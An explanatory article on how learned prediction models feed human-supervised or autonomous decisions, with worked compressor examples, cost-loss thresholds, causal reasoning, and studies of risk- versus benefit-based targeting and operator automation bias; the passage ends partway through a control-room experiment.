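# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous decisions from learned models, and what causal models add

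## Predictions, decisions and who makes them

A *learned model* is a computer program whose rule for turning observations into outputs comes from past data instead of being written by a programmer. Hospitals use learned models to estimate which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial if released. These estimates are called *predictions* and are usually probabilities. A prediction has an effect only when a person or a system acts on it. A system is commonly said to have a "human in the loop" when a person makes the decision using the model's prediction, and it is autonomous when the model's output triggers an action without anyone's approval. Here, *operator* means the person responsible for the decision, such as a control-room engineer, a doctor or a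 judge.

As of 2019, over 60% of the US population lived in places where judges could consult a risk score before trial, according to a count cited by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They criticize designers and buyers for judging most such systems by the accuracy of their predictions. Several steps lie between an accurate prediction and the better outcome the institution wants.

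### From observation to outcome

Suppose a gas plant depends on a compressor with a vibration sensor. One decision about it runs through five steps:

1. Observation: the sensor measures how strongly the compressor is vibrating, and the plant's records add its load, temperature and age.
2. Prediction: the model turns those readings into a probability that the compressor will fail soon.
3. Decision: the operator, or a rule in the software, chooses between leaving the machine alone, cutting its load and stopping it for repair.
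4. Action: a controller or a maintenance crew carries out the choice.
5. Outcome: the compressor fails or keeps running, and the plant bears the cost.

In Liu and colleagues' notation, *X* stands for the observations, *R*(*X*) for the risk, *D* for the decision and *Y* for the outcome. A *policy*, π(*X*), is a rule that assigns a decision to every possible *X*. Their *D* covers both the decision and the action. In a plant it is useful to distinguish the two, because an order to stop the machine can reach the crew too late.

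Using predictions to improve outcomes can fail at any step from prediction to decision to outcome. The Epic Sepsis Model, widely used in American hospitals, failed at the prediction. When outside researchers checked it, it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while producing alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. A pilot in employment services failed at the decision. Researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. By contrast, a data-driven advising scheme at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Liu and colleagues collect all these cases and give the mixed results as their reason for studying decisions and outcomes along with predictions.

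A person can take part in any of the five steps. In many American cities, caseworkers supplied the observations used to rank homeless people for housing, through a questionnaire that took an hour of conversation. An engineer may discount a prediction because she knows the sensor is loose. Someone may close the valve by hand, and someone has to record what happened afterwards, since those records train the next model. Most of the argument about human control, though, concerns what happens between the prediction and the action.

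### Three arrangements, and what "in the loop" means

In *decision support*, the model informs or recommends, and the operator decides. In *supervised autonomy*, the model acts while an operator watches and can stop it. In *full autonomy*, the model acts and no person reviews individual decisions in time to change them.

Decision support can leave out the recommendation. *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger, 2021) proposes this for skilled work. A loan officer, for example, would see similar past applications and the facts that weighed most, but no verdict. The GridOptions tool takes a similar approach. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator,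 a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It gives engineers evidence for and against a range of options, while a conventional tool would offer one answer to accept or reject.

Engineers first classified such arrangements by degree of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts entirely on its own. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by observing that a machine can take over four stages of the work, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A sepsis alarm may automate the first two completely and leave the rest to a doctor. The stages match the first four steps of the compressor's chain. The outcome has no matching stage because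 the scale describes how people and machines divide the work, not whether it succeeds.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the model suggests stopping the compressor while the operator is away from the desk, the compressor keeps running at level 5 because nobody approved the stop, but at level 6 it stops once the time to veto runs out.

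The phrase "human in the loop" obscures that difference. Computer scientists use it both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux would reserve it for *constitutive* involvement, where the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. A mandatory signature counts as constitutive, even if signing has become routine. They use "human on the loop" for *corrective* involvement, where the process produces a decision by default but a person can prevent, change or override it.

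Corrective involvement also varies in timing. A *synchronous* overseer can step in before a decision takes effect. An *asynchronous* one reads the logs later and changes how the system behaves next time. *Anticipatory* control means setting limits in advance and revising them with experience. One car can combine several forms of oversight. If it asks the driver to confirm each lane change, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If it picks its own route unless the driver objects, the driver is a synchronous switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, but a person may have adjusted how sensitive the brakes are.

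In decision support, a person must approve an output before it takes effect, while in supervised autonomy the system acts without approval but a person can intervene as it runs. Full autonomy has neither safeguard, though people may still set its limits beforehand and inspect its record afterwards. Which label fits a real system depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. For example, a credit agency's computer may produce a score automatically before a bank employee decides on the loan. In the *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision, even though the process as a whole looks like decision support.

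A person's position in the chain is a poor guide to how much control that person has. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as calling for a gate because it concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". On Baum and Laux's reading, an employee who clicks "approve" on every case could satisfy that wording without protecting anyone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which Baum and Laux take to mean that the overseer must be prepared and really able to intervene. They conclude that a good switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Their argument rests on definitions, and observation is needed to establish how many errors people in either position catch.

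They also distinguish cases by how much the person's judgment depends on what the machine shows. The greater the dependence, the less useful that judgment is as a check on the machine. A judge can read a risk score and still form a separate view of the defendant, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality display cannot form the same judgment without the display.

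### When to act on a prediction

Whoever decides needs a *decision rule*, which turns a prediction into an action. Weather forecasters use a simple one, the cost-loss model. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, from an Australian weather research centre, lays it out as a table of expenses. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event occurs. Doing nothing costs *L* if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. Put the cost of acting on the compressor at 5 and the loss from a failure at 100:

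| | Failure was coming | No failure was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

Let *p* be the predicted probability of failure. Acting costs *C* for certain. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* > *C*, that is, when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

With these numbers, the threshold is 5/100, or 5%. At a predicted risk of 3%, waiting costs 3 on average and acting costs 5, so the operator should leave the machine alone. At 8%, waiting costs 8 on average, so the operator should act.

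Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar rule for medicine from the benefit *B* of treating a patient who has the disease and the harm *H* of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). For the compressor, *B* is 95 (the 100 saved less the 5 spent) and *H* is 5, which gives 5% again. For cases where the doctor can order a test first, the paper derives one threshold for testing and another for treating without a test.

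The rule works only if the probabilities are right. If the model outputs 4% for cases that fail 20% of the time, the operator will wait even though waiting costs an average of 20. The value of a prediction also depends on how common failure is. CAWCR notes that this value peaks where the overall frequency of the event equals *C*/*L*. Suppose 5% of compressors in this condition failed. Always acting and never acting would each cost an average of 5 per case. With perfect predictions, the plant would spend 5 in one case out of twenty, an average of 0.25 per case.

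There is an assumption in the table that is easy to miss. The top left cell holds 5 and not 105, so if the operator acts, the failure does not happen. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, bring the assumption into the open for medical treatment. For a patient known to be at risk of some event, such as a second blood clot, their threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of the risk that the treatment removes. The same step works for the compressor. If acting prevents only a fraction *e* of failures, acting costs *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* on average, and it beats doing nothing when

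*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

If acting always prevents the failure, *e* is 1 and the threshold stays at 5%. If it works half the time, the threshold doubles to 10%. If it prevents one failure in twenty or fewer, even a certain prediction of failure does not justify acting.

The fraction *e* describes what the action does to the compressor, and a forecast of failure does not contain it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the point with two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas have no effect on the weather. A policymaker in a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Write π for the payoff (a different use of the letter from the policy above), *X*₀ for the action and *Y* for the outcome. The gain from a small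 change in the action is then

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + (∂π/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*₀).

The first term is the direct payoff of the action. Its size depends on *Y*, so estimating it requires a prediction. The last factor, ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀, is the effect of the action on the outcome. This effect is zero for umbrellas, so prediction is enough. For rain dances the first term is zero, and the decision depends on the effect.

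Their medical example is like the umbrella decision. A hip or knee replacement is worth its pain and expense only if the patient lives long enough to benefit, so they predicted which patients of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would die between one and twelve months after the operation. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused some of them. In a simulation, they reassigned operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients, which avoided 10,512 futile procedures and redirected $158 million a year.

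Many decisions require more than a prediction, and one prediction can serve two decisions that need different information. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the choice between jail and release before trial as a prediction problem. That is nearly right, since jail keeps a defendant from offending outside. But courts also use the same scores to assign *supervised release*, which can mean electronic monitoring in one county and counselling in another, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence on its efficacy mixed. A judge choosing supervised release needs to know both the risk and the effect of the programme. Similarly, the compressor's operator knows that a stopped compressor cannot fail in service, but needs to know whether cutting the load would prevent a failure.

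### Seeing, doing and imagining

A *causal model* represents which variables influence which, so people can use it to work out what would happen if someone took an action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* presents in a table.

The lowest level is seeing, where we ask what to expect given what we have observed. For example, the compressor's operator might ask how likely a failure is when vibration is strong. We can answer such questions with a learned model trained on past records. The next level is doing, where we ask what will happen if we take an action, such as whether the compressor will survive if we cut its load. Setting a variable by action, rather than observing its value, is an *intervention*, written do(*x*). The top level is imagining, where we ask what would have happened if we had acted differently.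 If the compressor failed last night at full load, we might ask whether it would have survived had the operator cut the load that afternoon. The answer is a *counterfactual*, and an accident investigator needs one before blaming the operator or the model.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels. A plant's operators could record vibration and failures for another ten years and still not know what cutting the load does. To find out, someone has to run an experiment or make assumptions about how the machine works, and those assumptions may be wrong.

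A plant, hospital or court choosing between a model that advises and a model that acts therefore faces three questions. Does a human operator catch the model's errors, or miss them and add others? What does a causal model add to an accurate prediction, given that someone must defend its assumptions? What evidence would show that either way of using a model is reliable enough for the job?

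## Why an accurate prediction can recommend the wrong action

A learned model estimates risk from records, and the records reflect whatever people did about the risk at the time. If people were good at preventing some kind of failure, it looks rare in the records. The model's low estimate can then be accurate and still lead the next operator to stop preventing that failure.

### The compressor that looks safe

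Suppose the plant has records of 2,000 compressor episodes (the numbers are fictional), half with high vibration and half with low. Operators treat high vibration as a warning and usually cut the load. When vibration is low, they leave the load alone.

| Vibration | Load cut? | Episodes | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| High | No | 100 | 30 | 30% |
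| High | Both together | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Low | No | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

A model trained on these records to predict failure from vibration alone will output 4.8% for high vibration and 6% for low. Both figures are correct as long as the operators behave as before. But cutting the load costs 5 and a failure costs 100, so the threshold for cutting it is 5%. Anyone who applies that threshold to these predictions will cut the load on low-vibration machines but not on high-vibration ones.

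The threshold is sound, but 4.8% is the wrong probability to compare with it. The *p* in the cost-loss rule is the probability of failure if the operator does nothing, which is 30% for high vibration. The 4.8% is a weighted average, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, and its weights describe the operators' habits, not the machine.

A better rule keeps the two risks apart. Write *r*₀ for the risk without the action and *r*₁ for the risk with it. The threshold for an action that prevents only some failures then becomes a rule to act when

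(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *L* > *C*.

For high vibration, the left side is (0.30 − 0.02) × 100 = 28, against a cost of 5. For low vibration, the records contain no episode with the load cut, so we can't estimate *r*₁ from them. Cutting the load would save at most 6, which is only slightly more than the cost, even if it prevented every failure. If it prevented the same share of failures as at high vibration, about 93%, it would save 5.6.

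Over 1,000 high-vibration episodes, following the model would cost 30,000, compared with 9,300 for the operators' old habits (4,500 for load cuts and 4,800 for failures) and 7,000 for cutting the load every time. These sums assume that the 100 episodes in which nobody cut the load were otherwise like the other 900. A hidden confounder, some factor that influenced both the operators' choice and the outcome, could make that assumption false.

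The amount of damage depends on who or what acts on the prediction. An experienced operator knows that her colleagues nearly always cut the load when a compressor shakes like that, so she reads 4.8% as the risk given that response and cuts the load too. The prediction does no harm here, but it doesn't seem to help either. A newcomer who knows only the 5% threshold may leave the machine running. An automatic controller with the same threshold will leave it running in all 1,000 episodes, and about 300 will end in failure, compared with 48 before.

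The engineers would notice that the failure rate was 30%, not the 4.8% the model had predicted. Retraining the model on the new records would not fix the problem. The new version would predict a 30% risk of failure at high vibration, so the controller would cut the load every time and the recorded risk would fall to 2%. The next version would learn that lower figure, and the controller would leave the machines running again.

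### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers came close to testing a model with this flaw on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A large project was trying out machine learning to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the programs produced rules that people could read, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

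The model was right to predict a lower risk of death for asthmatics with pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made it accurate.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC measures *discrimination* as the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but they could not see what similar patterns it contained. For example,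 pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed one of the datasets, 14,199 patients of whom 10.86% died, using a type of model whose terms people can plot and edit individually. It had the best AUC of the methods they compared, 0.857, and again showed the asthma effect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains those effects too. An expert can delete or redraw such a term, but the corrected value then comes from the expert's judgment. Hospitals so rarely gave asthmatics less intensive care that the records contain little evidence of what would have happened if they had. Correcting the term would also, if anything, slightly lower the model's score on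 a test using the same records, because the pattern is true of those patients.

Old records can also exaggerate a risk. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "zombie predictions" for estimates based on data from before a helpful reform. A model trained before a court introduced services that reduce rearrests will rate defendants as more dangerous than they now are. They suggest predicting the outcome separately under each possible action. For the shaking compressor, this means reporting 30% and 2% instead of 4.8%, and those two figures stay correct when the operators change their habits.

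### Harm that accuracy checks miss

The compressor's engineers could catch their mistake by comparing predictions with results, but this check does not always work. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose use harms patients while their predictions continue to score well.

Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone, but the side effects are hard on people with little time left, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who were benefiting and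 is still treating those who were not.

Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the fast tumours, and survival in that group drops to 20%. The AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups, so the model's predictions separate survivors from non-survivors better. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would consider the project a success.

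van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, and the new rule treats patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. A model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* if some group does worse than before. Take survival as the outcome and suppose the treatment helps every kind of patient. Then every such model is self-fulfilling, however good or bad its AUC was on the old records. Whether it is harmful depends on the old policy. If doctors used to treat everyone, the rule takes an effective treatment away from the patients with the worse prognosis. If they used to treat no one, the rule gives it to the patients with the better prognosis, and the same rise in AUC is a sign of benefit. In simulations,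 harmful self-fulfilling models turned up with treatment effects of ordinary size, sometimes with an increase in AUC of more than 0.1.

A model's AUC can fall because acting on its predictions helps patients. Suppose doctors give a preventive drug to people whom a model flags as likely to have a heart attack, and the drug works. Fewer of the flagged patients then have heart attacks, so the model appears less accurate. A hospital that judges the model by its accuracy may stop using it, even though its use was saving lives.

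Hospitals could also check calibration. A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match what happens, so that 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example this check would reveal the problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% of them survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. Calibration on the old records means that the prediction for each kind of patient equals their outcome rate under the old treatment. Calibration after deployment means that the same prediction equals their rate under the new treatment. The two rates are therefore equal, so either the treatment of those patients did not change or the change made no difference to them. Similarly, the 4.8% stays accurate when the experienced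 compressor operator uses the model, because she keeps doing what everyone did before.

The theorems do not cover past policies that treated some patients and not others, though most doctors work this way, and the plant's operators did too. They still show that good accuracy after deployment does not prove a model is safe.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, adds that such loops can entrench bias against disadvantaged groups when the training data already contain it. One precaution it describes is to withhold the model's recommended treatment from some patients, so that the records continue to show what happens without it. The drawback in the plant is that operators would have to deliberately let some shaking compressors run at full load.

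### When a prediction is enough

Prediction alone is enough for the umbrella decision because, as Raji and colleagues explain, people who already know how their action changes the outcome can work out from past records how each choice would have turned out. Prediction may also be enough for the Los Angeles homelessness-prevention programme. Researchers there use records from several public services to predict who is about to become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer them a sizeable cash subsidy. Liu and colleagues reason that if the subsidy is so effective that differences between recipients hardly matter, the county only has to find the right people in time.

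A *sufficient action* is one that improves the outcome for everybody, whatever their circumstances. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023), Liu and colleagues cite a proof that prediction alone is adequate for targeting help exactly when a sufficient action exists, which is a demanding condition. They analyse a model in which people have hidden states, and an institution can measure some of these imperfectly and change some of them through its actions. In this model, the measurement that best predicts the outcome is almost never the one most useful for choosing how to improve it. For example, a pupil's attendance might predict exam results better than any other measurement without showing whether the pupil needs tutoring, glasses or a quieter home.

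Even when a sufficient action is available, the decision requires a forecast of the right quantity. Stopping the compressor is close to a sufficient action, but the 4.8% forecast would still mislead anyone deciding whether to stop it.

Three quantities are in play here, and discussions of "risk" often run them together. In the notation of Raji and colleagues, *Y*(0) is the outcome without the action and *Y*(1) the outcome with it, and E[ · | *X*] is the average among cases with observations *X*. For high vibration:

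- the recorded risk, E[*Y* | *X*], is 4.8%;
- the baseline risk, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], is 30%;
- the benefit of acting, E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*], is 28 percentage points.

Ranking the machines by baseline risk puts the shaking ones first, and as far as the records show, ranking them by benefit does too. Much of the damage in the compressor and asthma cases therefore came from treating the recorded risk as the baseline risk. Researchers disagree about whether it is worth going further and ranking by benefit.

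### Wrong estimates that lead to the right action

Benefit is hard to estimate because it is the difference between two outcomes that nobody can observe together for the same case. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that decision-makers often do not need a good estimate, only one that falls on the correct side of the threshold for acting. Cutting the load is worthwhile if it prevents more than 5 failures in 100 episodes. For high vibration the true figure is 28, so an engineer who estimated 10 or 50 would be badly wrong but would still correctly decide to cut the load.

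At low vibration, a small error could reverse the decision, but a wrong choice would lose only 0.6 because the saving is 5.6 and the cost is 5. Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore recommend judging models by *regret*, the average amount by which the result of the model's chosen action falls short of the result of the best action. A model can have little regret despite large errors, or high regret from small errors that fall across the threshold. In a test on choosing music playlists for Spotify, a method trained to pick the better action beat one trained to estimate effects, even with more than half a billion observations to learn from.

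They conclude that confounded data may sometimes be a better basis for decisions than experimental data, which many statisticians would resist. Suppose a firm can train its model on a small randomised experiment, which is unbiased but noisy, or on years of ordinary business records, which are plentiful but confounded. If the bias in the records is too weak to push the estimate across the decision threshold, adding more records makes the right decision more likely. If the bias pushes the estimate further onto the correct side, the confounded data may be the better choice. If the bias pushes the estimate across the threshold, more records make the wrong decision more likely. The 4.8% is an example of this last case, because as an estimate of what the load cut would save, it falls just below the threshold of 5 when the true figure is 28. A firm cannot tell from observational records alone how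 large the bias is.

Fernández-Loría and Provost go further and defend using models with no causal content as stand-ins for benefit. They built two decision trees using data from Criteo, an advertising company that had randomly shown an advert to 85% of nearly 14 million users. The causal tree estimated how much the advert raised each user's chance of converting, meaning doing what the advert was meant to bring about. The other tree predicted who would convert without seeing the advert. On users held back for testing, the non-causal tree selected better people to advertise to, although the causal tree had learned from more than six times as much data. The features that predicted conversion also predicted response to the advert, and conversion was easier to predict.

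They expect such a stand-in to do well when outcomes and effects rise and fall together, when outcomes are easier to estimate, and when the scores serve only to rank people. It does badly in customer retention, where a firm has to account for customers its offer affects negatively. The compressor's model fails the first condition because load cuts save the most machines where recorded failures are fewest. Unlike that model, the Criteo tree learned only from users randomly assigned to see no advert, so earlier decisions did not affect its estimate of the baseline. Most organisations that target by predicted outcome do not have such records.

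### Targeting by risk and targeting by benefit

In 2017 the City University of New York and the behavioural-design group ideas42 sent reminders to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed their financial-aid applications. The reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) asked which students the university should remind if it could remind only half of them.

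Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding the half of students least likely to file would have raised filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone. These students are an obvious choice, since they have the most room to improve and a model can identify them from ordinary records, but reminding a random half would have achieved half of the gain. Reminding the half with the highest estimated benefit would have raised filing to 41.2%, or 68% of the gain. The figures come from the existing trial, which assigned reminders at random, so the researchers could compare reminded and unreminded students within whatever group a policy would have chosen. They ranked each student with a model fitted only to other students, because picking people by estimated benefit otherwise tends to pick those whose benefit is overestimated.

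The reminders seem to have worked best on students who were already close to filing. A text message does little for someone who has dropped out. Reminding the students most likely to file also did well, and it beat the causal model's targeting when the university could remind a large share of students. Athey and colleagues point out that targeting either the most or the least likely filers would have seemed reasonable beforehand, and that only the experiment showed which was better.

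The best policy they found predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then made a simple causal assumption that a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing. A reminder that raises one student's chance from 50% to 56% would then raise another's from 5% to only about 6%, so the policy gives priority to students with middling chances. The policy captured about 75% of the gain, more than the flexible causal model, whose estimates of individual benefit were noisy even with thousands of students. This result supports Fernández-Loría and Provost's view that predictions that are easy to make can be valuable, but the university needed a randomised trial to learn how to use them.

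Medical evidence points the same way. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, re-analysed two trials that had randomly assigned 10,672 people to intensive or standard blood pressure control. Intensively treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more, the conventional approach, reduced cardiovascular events over three years by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Intensively treating everyone with a positive estimated benefit reduced them by 9.36 points. By the same estimates, 78.9% of the people selected by the conventional rule did benefit. The two reductions are averages over differently chosen groups in a re-analysis of old trials, and the researchers say the approach needs validation. No one has yet shown in these data that doctors who followed the new rule would achieve the larger reduction.

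*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes another case in which the people who benefited were easy to overlook. When Oregon gave low-income residents access to Medicaid, a public health insurance program, the original study found no significant overall effect on blood pressure. A later analysis found that blood pressure did improve in a group of people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. Many American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, and such a ranking could easily put these people near the bottom.

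Elsewhere, a person's risk is only weakly related to how much an intervention would help them. An American programme for unemployed people scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services and training. Liu and colleagues report that the predicted duration was in general unrelated to how much the services helped. They also studied supervised release in Cook County, Illinois. On average, supervision did somewhat more to prevent missed court dates among riskier defendants, so risk was a passable guide to who would benefit. But the estimated effects were larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others at similar levels of risk, so a single risk cut-off could assign electronic monitoring to some people who would benefit less than others who were left out.

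A plant can consider only benefit when choosing among its compressors, but people may have a claim to help because they are badly off, even if the same money would achieve more for someone else. Liu and colleagues accept this as a good reason to target by baseline risk, but they object when an agency adopts that priority by accident, because a risk score was available. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) gives some idea of how strong the priority would have to be to justify targeting by risk. Targeting by risk generally produced more welfare than choosing at random, unlike in the student-aid trial. Targeting by benefit did better still, even with confounded estimates and extra weight on the worst-off, unless policymakers cared about reaching high-risk people almost regardless of whether the help worked. That result came from simulated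 estimates of benefit that were more accurate than present methods produce, and the difficulty of obtaining such estimates helps explain why agencies still rank people by risk.

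## How an operator uses a model's advice

In decision support, a model's estimate only appears on a screen, and its effect depends on the operator, who has other screens to watch and her own ideas about the machine. A plant could therefore have an excellent estimate of how much a load cut would help and still get no benefit from it.

### From alert to action

Suppose the compressor's screen shows an alert recommending a load cut. The operator has to notice it, compare it with her own reading of the machine, weigh the two if they disagree, and then follow the advice or override it.

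An operator can't use a model's advice if she never sees the alert, and she can miss one without being careless. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, report that several people running a simulated chemical plant with an AI adviser did not immediately notice its suggestions.

Comparing a model's alert with her own reading helps an operator only if she has information that the model lacks. She may hear a grinding noise that the sensor does not pick up, or remember that the sensor came loose last week. If she looks only at the same vibration figure that the model used, her agreement adds very little evidence that the alert is correct.

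*Automation bias* means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An operator who knows the sensor is loose but still cuts the load to follow the recommendation on the screen shows automation bias. If she could not have known the sensor was loose, she made reasonable use of a faulty tool. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that agreeing with an AI can feel safer, because an expert who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice.

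An *unjustified override* is the opposite error, in which the operator rejects advice that the evidence supports. In the simulated plant, participants who could not tell whether their actions were working often abandoned the recommended steps and tried other procedures, some of them wrong. Others had the written procedure open beside the AI's suggestions, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI, although its steps were largely a shortened version of the same procedure.

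Someone who accepts good advice can still carry it out badly. Some participants skipped crucial steps. One tried to close a window on the screen but pressed the emergency shutdown button, because it and the close button were both blue.

Operators get poor feedback on their overrides. If the risk of failure is 30%, an operator who ignores the advice to cut the load will see no failure seven times in ten, and each time she may take the result as proof that she was right. To judge overrides fairly, a supervisor has to consider what the operator knew at the time and look at many cases together.

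### Why most alarms are false

Even a good alarm is usually wrong when the fault it detects is rare. Suppose the plant adds an alarm for a bearing fault that is present in 1% of checks. The alarm's *sensitivity*, the share of real faults that set it off, is 95%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy machines that leave it silent, is also 95%. In 10,000 checks:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
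| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. Most are false because healthy checks outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the healthy checks produces far more alarms than catching 95% of the faulty ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of real alarms only to 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 49%.

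An operator who investigates every alarm will find nothing five times out of six, so she may start responding slowly or not at all. With the plant's usual costs (5 for a load cut, 100 for a failure), that would be a mistake, because every alarm carries a 16% risk, well above the 5% threshold. If each fault leads to a failure unless someone cuts the load, acting on all 590 alarms costs 2,950, while ignoring them costs 9,500.

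She might do better by checking the machine herself first. Suppose her inspection gives the right answer 80% of the time, for faulty and healthy machines alike, and her mistakes are independent of the model's. Among the 590 alarms, she would confirm 76 real faults and 99 false ones, so a confirmed alarm has a 43% chance of being real. She would clear 396 false alarms and, wrongly, 19 real ones. A cleared alarm therefore has a 4.6% chance of being real, which is just under the threshold, so she is justified in overriding it.

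Her inspections save little when the remedy is a load cut. Acting only on the alarms she confirms costs 875 for load cuts and 1,900 for the 19 failures, or 2,775 in all. That is 175 less than acting on every alarm, or about 0.30 per inspection. Inspections save much more when the remedy is expensive. If the only remedy were a shutdown costing 20, the best policy without inspections would be to ignore the alarms, at a cost of 9,500. Inspections would reduce that cost to 5,400, a saving of about 7 per inspection. These savings depend on her errors being independent of the model's, and they shrink if she relies on the same sensor as the model.

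The sums also depend on her staying equally attentive through all 590 alarms. Operators have reason to be wary of tools that need too much attention. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic power-grid operators. They regarded automation as essential but were hesitant about it because they had dealt with too many tools and outdated systems.

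### An experiment in a control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested how different kinds of support affect people responding to alarms. They recruited 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and unranked alarms. The second had alarms ranked by priority. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same support as the third, plus an AI adviser that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps for recovery.

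The adviser was only partly a learned model. Its designers built the core from physical equations and expert knowledge and added a trained component to choose exact settings. When an automatic nitrogen control failed, for example, the core recommended a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the trained component picked 5.6.

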